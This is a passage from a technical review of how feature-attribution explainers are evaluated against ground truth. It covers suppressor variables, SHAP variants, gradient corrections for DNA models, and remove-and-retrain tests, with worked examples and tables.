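Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the experiment with formulas. In their version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $c$, which may be less than 1. They did not train a classifier but used the best possible one, whose weights are proportional to

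$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_2 = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In one of their examples ($s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$, $c = 0.8$), this classifier has an accuracy of about 97%, compared with 87% using $x_1$ alone. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would keep the suppressor.

The table shows several methods applied to the simpler model $x_1 - x_2$ when $z = 1$ and $\eta = -0.5$. The features are then $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, and the output is 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.

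| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, unknown features drawn independently | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, unknown features conditioned on known ones | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Conditional SHAP assigns $x_2$ a value of 0.27, the average of what it adds to the expected output when it comes first and when it comes second. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0, so it adds nothing when it comes first. Knowing only $x_1 = 0.5$ raises the expected output to $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$, and knowing both raises it to 1, so $x_2$ adds 0.54 when it comes second.

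Wilming and colleagues found that LIME, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that reverses a prediction) also assign importance to the suppressor. Only the activation pattern, FIRM, M-plots and one Shapley calculation based on explained variance gave it exactly zero. FIRM and M-plots both use the average output for each value of a feature, and all four methods use the correlations in the data. Their published formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, although for a linear model the method multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. This does not change the conclusion, since the suppressor's score is generally nonzero either way.

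Tests that remove features support the explainers' results here. Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves the model with only $x_1$, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. Under such a test, an explanation that highlights $x_2$ would therefore count as faithful. Wilming and colleagues treat this as a defect of the test, but we would also expect it if $x_2$ matters to the model.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

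Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, took the association criterion to images and non-linear networks. Their pictures of 64 by 64 pixels contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, blended into a background. There are four tasks:

- Linear: a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right determines the class.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes scale the background's brightness instead of being added to it.
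- Rigid: the T or L appears at a random place and rotation.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

For the linear and multiplicative tasks, the ground truth covers both possible locations in every image, because an empty location is also evidence.

The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use pixels just outside a tetromino, called suppressors, to estimate and remove the noise inside it. Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They required only 80% test accuracy, and average accuracies ranged from 85.8% to 100%, so only some of the models were near-perfect.

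Explanations usually scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to the suppressors. But they also adjusted the tetrominoes' strength separately for each background. In the rigid task, where the attribution share fell most clearly, the tetrominoes had a weight of 0.575 against independent noise and 0.375 against smoothed noise, so their fainter signal may have caused some of the decline. The XOR task allows a fairer comparison, because the weight was 0.1 for both backgrounds and every model was at least 99.9% accurate.

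A Laplace filter, which detects edges, outperformed nearly all the explainers on the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds. Smooth noise has few sharp edges, so the filter probably found the outlines of the shapes. The filter uses only the image, so it would produce the same map for any network, even an untrained one. An explanation can therefore score well against this ground truth without containing any information about the model.

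The XOR task also raises a problem for the association criterion. Each shape is light or dark equally often in both classes, so none of its pixels is individually associated with the class. Under the strict form of the criterion, no tetromino pixel could count as important, although a classifier cannot do better than chance without them. Clark and colleagues include these pixels in the ground truth. They can do so because their version of the criterion also covers features associated with the label by construction, but they describe that version as equivalent to the earlier criterion.

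A looser rule could include any feature that is informative once other features are known. The XOR pixels would then qualify, but so would $x_2$, which together with $x_1$ determines the label exactly. Designers have to know how the data arose to include the pixels and exclude $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their criterion applies to one feature at a time and that settings with interactions need clearer definitions.

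### Is it an error to highlight a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues argue that, for most of the purposes people have in mind, an explanation should highlight only features associated with the label. An April 2026 version of their paper calls this requirement the statistical association property. An explainer has the property if every feature it gives a significant nonzero score is associated with the label. Most popular explainers lack it. A radiologist may reject a good model if the explanation highlights tissue unrelated to cancer. In the 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues describe a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that corrects for sex will diagnose more accurately, but a clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may conclude that it affects the risk of the disease.

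Those who want an explainer to report what the model uses can reply that the clinician has misread a correct explanation. Including the suppressor also has practical value. If the instrument that records $x_2$ broke and always returned 0, the accuracy of the model $x_1 - x_2$ would drop to 84%. An engineer who relied on the activation pattern would have no warning of this and might stop collecting $x_2$ to save money.

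The activation pattern can also fail to distinguish models that use different features. If a model's output equals the label, each feature has the same covariance with the output as with the label, whichever features the model uses. In the earlier example of two patches that always match, the pattern would give both patches the same score even if the classifier used only the left one. It also couldn't show whether a cancer detector relied on the tumours or on a timestamp that always accompanied them.

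The dispute is partly about what it means to use a feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that the output of a model equivalent to $x_1 - x_2$, up to sign, is independent of the suppressor, $x_2$. They say that even an intervention on the suppressor would leave the output unchanged. This is true if the intervention changes the source of the noise, because $x_1$ then changes too and the two effects cancel. But if someone edits only the recorded value of $x_2$, the output changes by the full amount of the edit. A model that corrects for sex may produce predictions unrelated to sex while still responding strongly to the entry in the "sex" column.

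Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that most existing explainers aim to identify those features. They also say that no single explanation can meet the needs of developers, doctors and regulators. They mainly object to using an explanation that answers one question to answer a different one. On that view, attribution to $x_2$ is a failure if the explainer was supposed to find features associated with the disease. It is not explanation error in the sense of $E - M$, and a benchmark based on association cannot measure that error where models use suppressors.

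They recommend newer methods that extend the activation pattern to non-linear models, including PatternGAM and PatternLocal. These satisfy the association property under stated conditions and have done better in some benchmarks with non-linear data. An earlier extension, PatternNet, did well on the linear task in *XAI-TRIS* and was among the best methods on XOR, where both shapes are always in the same place, but it did worse when the shape could move.

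### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers also debate whether SHAP should fill in unknown features independently of the known features (the interventional version) or in line with their correlations (the conditional version). Chen and colleagues compare the two on a linear model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Only the conditional version gives credit to body mass index, which is not an input to the model.

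They recommend the interventional version when someone wants to know how a model behaves. In their credit example, they ranked each loan applicant's features by SHAP value, set up to ten of them to the average one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The interventional ranking reduced the log odds much faster. But for a linear model, a feature's interventional value is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

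where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its mean. This is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its mean, so the test uses the same definition of importance as the explainer and the result could hardly have been different.

For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional version. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. Keeping the interventional version but training an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, gave a similar improvement. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

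An attribution can be true to the data in this sense and still fail the association criterion. In the suppressor example, conditional SHAP gave $x_2$ a score of 0.27, and averaged over all cases, $x_2$ gets about 22% of the attribution. Conditional SHAP credits a feature for what it adds to the other features, so it can credit one that is uninformative alone.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the arguments for the conditional and interventional versions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and recommended the interventional one for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one creates unrealistic inputs. In the suppressor example, $x_1 - x_2$ is always +1 or −1 in real cases, but it can be any number if $x_2$ comes from a different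 case.

The conditional version also has a practical disadvantage, because it requires estimating how the features depend on each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares estimation methods and describes the debate as ongoing. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value into parts to unify the two versions. More recent work tends to keep both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional ones for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two on four prediction tasks with US census data.

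### Sensitivity and contribution

Explainers can also give opposite signs to a feature that they all score as important. In the table for $x_1 - x_2$, the gradient gives $x_2$ a score of −1 and Integrated Gradients gives it +0.5. Both scores are correct, because increasing $x_2$ would lower the output, but its actual value is below the baseline of zero, which raises it. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the difference between the output and a reference output among the features.

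Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, examine this difference with a network trained on data from

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

where $X_2$ has a mean of 2 and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the network has learned the formula and $X_2 = 2$, the gradient for $X_2$ is 1. Its contribution is 2 relative to a baseline of zero, but 0 relative to the mean. For $X_3$, the gradient is $2X_3$ and the contribution relative to zero is $X_3^2$. At $X_3 = -0.5$ these are −1 and 0.25, so they differ in sign as well as size.

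Koenen and Wright therefore reject gradients as a ground truth for methods that divide the output among the features. Their objection also applies to the tabular benchmark of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, where lowering each feature by one small step made the plain gradient look nearly perfect. A ground truth based on contributions would be an equally unfair test of the gradient, which is correctly zero wherever the function is flat.

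They tested the explainers on simulated tables with 12 features that have additive effects. For each feature, they correlated its attribution with its true contribution over 1,000 test cases, and repeated this with 200 networks. Methods that use a mean baseline or approximate Shapley values had high correlations. For continuous features, the gradient's correlations varied widely around zero. This is expected for linear effects, since the true gradient is the same in every case while the contribution changes.

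In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the test was whether ranking features by absolute score in each case identified those 10. The gradient was now almost perfect for linear effects, even with little training data. Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline did noticeably worse. It gives a feature with a large effect a score near zero whenever the feature's value is close to the mean, so that feature can rank below one that has no effect. Taken separately, the two simulations support opposite conclusions about the gradient.

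Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between explainers. Their correlation measure ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, so two explainers can both score close to 1 even when one gives $X_2$ a contribution of 2 and the other gives it 0. Because they took the true contributions from the formula that generated the data, any mistake by the network would count against the explainer. None of their simulated features were correlated, so the data contained no suppressors.

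## Do more accurate models receive better explanations?

When a comparison includes weak classifiers, explanation scores should rise with accuracy even if the explainer never improves. A classifier that guesses need not use the intended features, while one that has learned the rule usually does, so the classifier error $d(M,G)$ tends to shrink as accuracy rises. Whether scores still vary among near-perfect classifiers is a separate question, because differences in accuracy can explain very little of that variation.

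### Comparing weak and strong models

Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, generated strings from formal grammars. A grammar is a set of replacement rules, and a program applies them until only final symbols, such as 0 and 1, remain. Some rules write final symbols. If the program applies one of these rules more than a set number of times, the string is positive, and the symbols that rule wrote are the ground truth. In one example with a threshold of two, the string 11000000 is positive because the program applied the rule for "00" three times, and the last six symbols are the ground truth. The ground-truth symbols can appear anywhere in a string, so a classifier cannot succeed by reading a fixed position.

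Yalcin and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and explained their predictions with LIME and a version of SHAP for trees. They scored explanations only for positive strings that the forest classified correctly. The score is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked symbols that belong to the ground truth, where $k$ is 6 or 8.

Across grammars with 20 to 60 rules, this score correlated with the forest's AUC at 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME. But grammars with more rules were harder for the forests and for both explainers. If two quantities are related only through a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with it. For strings of length 20, the number of rules correlated with the AUC at −0.88 and with SHAP's score at −0.97, so the number of rules alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 between AUC and score. Over the four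 string lengths, these products average 0.82 for SHAP and 0.61 for LIME, both higher than the reported correlations. The comparison is rough because the correlations with the number of rules use average performances, which usually correlate more strongly than individual results. Still, the difficulty of the data could account for the whole relationship.

Another of their experiments is more informative because it kept the grammars the same and varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 5,000 strings. The forests' AUC and SHAP's score both rose with more data, but LIME's score hardly changed. The forests probably came closer to the rule, and LIME's own errors may have hidden the improvement.

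The scores also have a high chance level. A positive string of length 20 needs at least seven uses of the same rule, so at least seven of its 20 symbols are in the ground truth. A random selection of symbols would therefore score at least 35% on average. If the rule writes two symbols at a time, this minimum is 70%. A change in the grammar could thus move the score by changing the size of the ground truth, even if the forest and the explainer stayed the same.

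Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, used a more realistic task. They took magnetic resonance images of about 1,000 healthy brains and added three to five artificial lesions to each image, either all round or all irregular. The network had to classify each image by lesion shape. The explanation score is precision, the fraction of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie in lesions, where $n$ is the number of lesion pixels.

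Oliveira and colleagues used VGG-16 networks, half pretrained to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet and half to distinguish male from female brains. They then retrained the networks on the lesions, adjusting only the early layers in some and the whole network in others. All but the least retrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy. The explanation score correlated strongly with accuracy, although the comparison used only the 2,371 test images that every network classified correctly.

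The networks trained first on photographs were more accurate throughout, but every explainer produced worse explanations for them when only the early layers had been retrained. Oliveira and colleagues also compared networks of similar accuracy and found that those trained first on brain images consistently had better explanations. They suggest that the networks trained first on photographs still contain detectors for objects such as cats and dogs, which disturb the heat maps.

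Such detectors might also respond to brain tissue and shift the network's score, in which case a faithful explanation would show their influence. But explanations degraded most with Deconvolution and, to some extent, guided backpropagation. Other explainers degraded less on the same networks, so part of the problem must lie in how these two methods trace the output back to the pixels.

The lesions in an image are also redundant, because they are all of the same type and a network needs to recognise only one. If an image has four lesions of equal size and the network relies on one, a faithful map might score little more than 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues note that the explanations generally did not highlight every lesion. A network that uses more lesions may be more accurate than one that uses fewer, and it will also get a higher explanation score even if the explainer is equally faithful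 to both. For every explainer, the scores of individual images ranged from very good to very poor even when overall accuracy was high.

The evidence from language models is weaker. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.80 between the published factual accuracy of three models and the quality of their attributions, and proposes attribution quality as a proxy for reliability. With three data points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

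### Explanations that change while predictions stay the same

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, asked how closely explanations follow predictions. They used 30,000 small convolutional networks that other researchers had trained with randomly chosen settings, such as the optimiser and the size of the starting weights. For each image, they estimated how much changing a setting altered the prediction and the explanation, then correlated the two effects. Their ideal reference was an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, which gives a correlation of 1.

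Karimi and colleagues sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. The correlations were far below 1 in every group. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlations were higher among the more accurate networks but dropped again in the top 1%. The researchers then recomputed the explanations for shuffled predictions to estimate how much of the settings' influence passed through the prediction. The influence that did so fell further below the ideal as the networks became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction.

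Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because developers are more likely to deploy accurate networks. But in the earlier example, the two patches always match, so switching from a classifier that reads the left patch to one that reads the right changes no predictions. A faithful explanation should still move from the left patch to the right. By Karimi and colleagues' standard, this explanation would respond to something other than the prediction, even though its explanation error is zero.

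Accurate networks also tend to agree in their predictions, as Karimi and colleagues observed, so changing a setting produces little variation in predictions for the explanations to correlate with. The groups are percentiles, so even the top 1% may not be near perfect, especially since each network has fewer than 5,000 weights and one of the four datasets was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

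### Holding performance fixed

Researchers can rule out accuracy as the cause of differences in explanation scores by comparing models that are equally accurate. The graph networks of Fontanesi and colleagues all had an accuracy of 1, but their explanation scores still differed between architectures.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) makes a similar comparison across 24 datasets. Models with identical predictive behaviour often had substantially different attributions. Models of the same class, such as two tree-based models, mostly agreed, and the disagreements were mainly between classes. The study concludes that the choice of model class can determine which features get credit for a decision. As with the molecule models of Sundar and Colwell, disagreement alone does not show that any of the explanations is wrong. Agreement within a class does not prove the explanations correct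 either, because an explainer could make the same mistake on similar models.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares four architectures on WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps. It uses the Deletion and Insertion metrics, which remove or add the highest-ranked pixels first. To rule out accuracy as the cause of the differences in the architectures' scores, it repeats the test on the 140 of 198 images that all four networks classified correctly.

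| Network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.554 | 0.518 |
| ResNet-18 with attention | 0.499 | 0.543 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.452 | 0.456 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.216 | 0.711 |

The vision transformer (ViT) has by far the best deletion and insertion scores. General sensitivity to missing pixels probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because a network that lost confidence whenever anything was deleted would have a low deletion score but would be unlikely to have the highest insertion score. The gap could also arise because the network relies on fewer pixels or because the explainer suits this architecture better.

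Restricting the test to images that all four networks classified correctly does not make the networks equally accurate, and they were not all near perfect on this sample. Each of the other 58 images was misclassified by at least one network, so at least one network made 15 or more errors, which puts its accuracy at no more than 92.4%.

Explanations can differ less between training runs than between architectures. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten variants of each of several architectures to predict how authentic people judge an image to be. Within an architecture, the variants' LIME maps had an average pixel-level correlation of about 0.85. But LIME's linear models only moderately matched the networks they described, so stable maps can still be inaccurate.

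### A gradient that the data never constrain

In one case from genomics, explanations differ for a reason that can be stated exactly. DNA is a sequence built from four letters, A, C, G and T, and proteins that regulate genes recognise short patterns in it, called motifs. A network receives each letter in one-hot encoding, as four numbers of which one is 1 and the others are 0. For example, A is $(1,0,0,0)$ and C is $(0,1,0,0)$.

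At every position, the four numbers add up to 1. Geometrically, all possible inputs lie on a plane within a four-dimensional space. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that training says nothing about how the network should behave away from this plane. Suppose we change a network $f$ by adding a term for one position:

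$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The expression in brackets is zero for every DNA sequence, so $\tilde f$ and $f$ give the same output whatever the value of $c$. They therefore have the same accuracy and loss on any test set. But their gradients at this position differ by $c$ in all four components. The gradient can therefore contain an arbitrary component pointing away from the plane.

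Majdandzic and colleagues remove this component by subtracting the average over the four letters. With $g_{l,a}$ for the gradient at position $l$ and letter $a$, the corrected gradient is

$$g^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = g_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} g_{l,b}$$

The table shows the correction for three made-up cases where the sequence has an A at the position. The first two rows describe the same position in two networks that differ only by the added term.

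| Position | Gradient (A, C, G, T) | Mean | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a motif, first network | (1.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.9, −0.3, −0.4, −0.2) |
| In a motif, second network | (0.4, −0.8, −0.9, −0.7) | −0.5 | (0.9, −0.3, −0.4, −0.2) |
| Outside any motif, first network | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

An explainer that reports the gradient for the letter present would give the A in the motif a score of 1.4 in the first network and 0.4 in the second. It would also give 0.6 to the position outside the motif, although replacing that letter with any other would not change the output, to a first approximation. After the correction, the A scores 0.9 in both networks and the other position scores 0.

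The correction does not affect the gradient's estimates for real changes to the sequence. When C replaces A in the motif, the estimated change in output is $0.2 - 1.4 = -1.2$ with the original gradient and $-0.3 - 0.9 = -1.2$ with the corrected one.

### What the correction achieved

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained three to five core motifs from a small set, and negative ones drew their motifs from a much larger pool. The researchers trained four types of convolutional network, each 50 times with different starting weights, and compared the explanations with the known motif positions.

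The correction consistently improved agreement with the motifs for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over several baselines). Agreement improved on three measures: attribution AUC, area under the precision-recall curve, and cosine similarity. The correction did not involve retraining the networks, so their predictions and accuracy stayed the same.

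They also measured the angle between the gradient and the plane. At 0° there is nothing to remove, and at 90° the whole gradient is noise of this kind. In a typical explanation, the angle exceeded 30° at about 20–40% of positions, 45° at 10–20% and 60° at 5–15%. Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the learned functions largely align with the plane. However, a gradient pointing in a random direction in four dimensions would exceed these angles 39%, 18% and 6% of the time, so the alignment is not very strong overall. This may be because most positions lie outside the motifs and have little effect on the output.

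Real sequences have no known ground truth, so the average explanation of 50 networks served as a substitute. The correction brought individual explanations closer to this average, especially where the angle was large. But averaging also cancels noise that varies randomly between networks, so any method that removes such noise would tend to move an explanation towards the average. The results on artificial sequences are better evidence that the correction helps.

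The correction makes little visible difference at positions with low attribution scores, where many of the large angles occur, and Majdandzic and colleagues stress that other sources of noise remain. Integrated Gradients can have a further problem because its usual baseline for DNA is all zeros. This baseline is not a valid sequence, so the network's output for it is arbitrary, much like the output of Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network for a black image. Replacing one letter at a time and rerunning the network needs no correction, because every altered input is still a valid sequence.

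### Does the noise belong to the model or to the explainer?

Whether the noise is explanation error depends on which inputs the model ground truth $M$ covers. If $M$ describes how the network responds to any set of four numbers, the uncorrected gradient is right and the noise comes from the model. If $M$ describes how the network responds to DNA, $f$ and $\tilde f$ have the same $M$ because they give the same output for every sequence. An explainer that gives them different scores must be wrong about at least one, so the noise is explanation error.

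The second definition fits the purpose better, since biologists want to know which letters matter and cannot make a sequence with half an A. It also distinguishes this case from the earlier model $x_1 + 0.9x_2$, where the noise feature changed the score for real inputs. That noise is part of the model under either definition, so correcting the gradient should not remove it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that leads to the same conclusion. Attribution scores must predict the effects of a set of interventions, and the model's training must have covered the resulting inputs. The uncorrected gradient fails the second condition because the small changes it describes produce inputs that are not DNA. But under this definition, developers could also address the problem by training the network on such inputs.

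Majdandzic and colleagues found that training affects the noise. Larger random starting weights made it worse, and adding the correction to the training objective can align the function with the plane. Two networks that predict equally well may therefore get different explanation scores because their starting weights differed. An evaluator who omitted the correction could mistake this for a difference in how well the networks learned the motifs.

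Other design choices affect both what the network learns and the noise in its gradient. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) varied the size of the first-layer filters and the amount of max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each stretch of the sequence. Networks that could assemble a motif from parts in their deeper layers tended to learn partial motifs in the first layer, while those with less opportunity to do so tended to learn whole ones. Both types of filter can help detect the same motif, so the networks may differ only in where they represent it, not in which letters they use.

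Koo and Ploenzke (2021) studied the activation function in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*. Majdandzic and colleagues, who used the same artificial sequences, write that an exponential function in the first layer helps both shallow and deep networks learn robust motifs from those sequences. They also tested networks on data about which parts of the genome are accessible to proteins. There, uncorrected explanations showed known motifs better for networks that predicted a value for every letter, especially with exponential activations.

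Switching to an exponential activation need not reduce predictive performance. DeepSTARR is a network that predicts how strongly a DNA sequence enhances gene activity. The correlations between its two outputs and the measured values were 0.68 and 0.75 with the usual activation, and 0.68 and 0.76 with the exponential one. Majdandzic and colleagues had to lower the learning rate and add dropout (switching off random units during training) for the exponential version, so the two versions differ in more than the activation.

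### Better explanations from a less accurate network

Training for better explanations can also make predictions worse. Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, studied pairs of molecules that share a large core but differ at least tenfold in how strongly they act on a protein. They assume the atoms outside the core cause this difference in activity. An explanation passes their main test if these atoms have a higher average score in the more active molecule, so random scores would pass about half the time.

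Their new training objective adds a term for each pair of molecules $i$ and $j$:

$$L_{\text{UCN}} = \bigl[(u_i - u_j) - (y_i - y_j)\bigr]^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured activity on a logarithmic scale, and $u_i$ is the network's estimate from its internal representations of the atoms outside the common core. The term encourages the network to derive the difference in activity from those atoms. As a control, Amara and colleagues trained other networks with a similar term that uses the predictions for the whole molecules. These networks train on the same pairs, but the term doesn't specify which atoms should explain the difference.

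Each of the 350 proteins has its own separately trained model. The table shows the average prediction error on test molecules and the correlation between predicted and measured activity. Proteins with more test data count more in the weighted figures.

| Model | Error | Weighted error | Correlation | Weighted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
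| Graph network, control term | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Graph network, new term | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Compared with ordinary training, the new term improved explanations for 60–66% of the proteins, depending on the explainer. Explanations were also generally better than with the control term, so the improvement did not come only from training on pairs. But the average prediction error rose by 38%, from 0.34 to 0.47. Amara and colleagues regard the differences in predictive performance as minor because most lie within one standard deviation. However, that standard deviation reflects differences between proteins, so a protein-by-protein comparison could still show a consistent loss.

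The explainers were the same before and after, so the gain must come from a change in the networks. The simplest interpretation is that classifier error fell, because the new term rewards a network for using the atoms counted as responsible in the test. These networks predict a quantity instead of a class, but the distinction between $M$ and $G$ still applies. The explainers may also have described the new networks more accurately, but the test cannot show whether they did.

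A random forest still had the best explanations, although its average error was almost the same as the ordinary graph network's. Amara and colleagues explained its predictions by masking, which changes one atom at a time and records the effect on the prediction. For the forest, they replaced the atom with a type that did not occur in the data, while for the graph networks they set the atom's features to zero. The forest's advantage may therefore come partly from the model and partly from this difference in masking.

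## Can the two errors be separated on real data, where no ground truth is known?

Nobody has written down the rule that connects a chest X-ray to a diagnosis, so a hospital that wants to check an explainer has neither $G$ nor $M$. Researchers have instead tried removing features and measuring the change in accuracy, randomizing the model's weights, predicting the model's output from the highlighted features, and comparing heat maps with the regions doctors marked.

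### Removing features and retraining

The Deletion metric, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, needs no ground truth, but the network's output may change because the image is damaged rather than because information is lost. To measure this effect, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network that was right on 76.68% of intact photographs was right on only 0.5% of the damaged ones. New networks trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Much of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures were unlike its training data.

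ROAR (remove and retrain) therefore trains new networks after every removal. It computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch on the modified images. The better the explainer, the faster the accuracy should fall. For comparison, ROAR also removes pixels at random and along edges found by a simple filter.

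The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad did worse than the single explanations it averages. Two variants, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

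The label is positive if $z > 0$, $\eta$ is noise that all features share, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only the first four features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues took the worst possible ranking, with the 12 other features on top, and removed features in that order. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that only ROAR, the method with retraining, showed that the ranking was bad.

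But the 12 features are suppressors. The best linear weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{|d|^2 + 0.01}\,d$$

so a feature with no information about the label still gets a weight, which helps to cancel $\eta$. The original model did depend on these features, and the fall in its accuracy was correct evidence of that. After retraining, a new model could cancel the noise with the remaining four features alone. ROAR shows whether the label is predictable without the removed features, which is a question about the data.

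Retraining can make a correct explanation look worthless. For the classifier that reads only the left of two patches that always match, a faithful explanation highlights the left patch. ROAR removes that patch from every image, the retrained classifier reads the right one instead, and accuracy stays at 100%. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone, and they test several levels of removal to detect the eventual drop. In this example, though, accuracy drops only when both patches are gone, whichever was removed first, so the drop shows that the patches are redundant but not which one the original classifier read.

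A drop in accuracy is better evidence. If the original model had used none of the features that ROAR removed, a retrained model could in principle have learned the same function and matched its accuracy. A clear drop therefore suggests that the original model used at least some of those features. The shape of the explanation can also distort the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

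### Keeping the highlighted features instead

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) describe the paradox that judging an explanation requires exact knowledge of how the model behaves, yet people want explanations because they lack this knowledge. Cai and colleagues accept that evaluators must work indirectly, and they trace ROAR's poor results for well-founded explainers partly to the sign of the scores.

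ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so features with large negative attributions remain, and these can still help to identify the class. Suppose the scores for "kite" and "parachute" are 2 and 1 before the softmax, which gives "kite" a probability of 0.73. A patch of blue sky adds 0.5 to the score for "kite" and 1 to the score for "parachute". The probability of "kite" drops to 0.62, so the sky gets a negative attribution for that class, although it raised the score for "kite". If ROAR leaves the sky in the picture, a retrained network can learn to use it.

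One remedy is to rank features by absolute score. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest, and measure how much accuracy a retrained network recovers. In another version, they freeze the network's hidden layers and retrain only the final classification layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the training time. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and stays closer to the original model.

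The frozen version also has an advantage when features are redundant. The table shows four tests applied to the classifier that reads only the left patch, assuming the classes are equally common. The last row also assumes that the classifier's hidden layers pass on information about only the left patch.

| Test | Accuracy if the explanation highlights the left patch (correct) | Accuracy if it highlights the right patch (wrong) |
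|---|---|---|
| Remove the highlighted patch, no retraining | 50% | 100% |
| Remove it and retrain everything | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only the highlighted patch and retrain everything | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only the highlighted patch and retrain the last layer | 100% | 50% |

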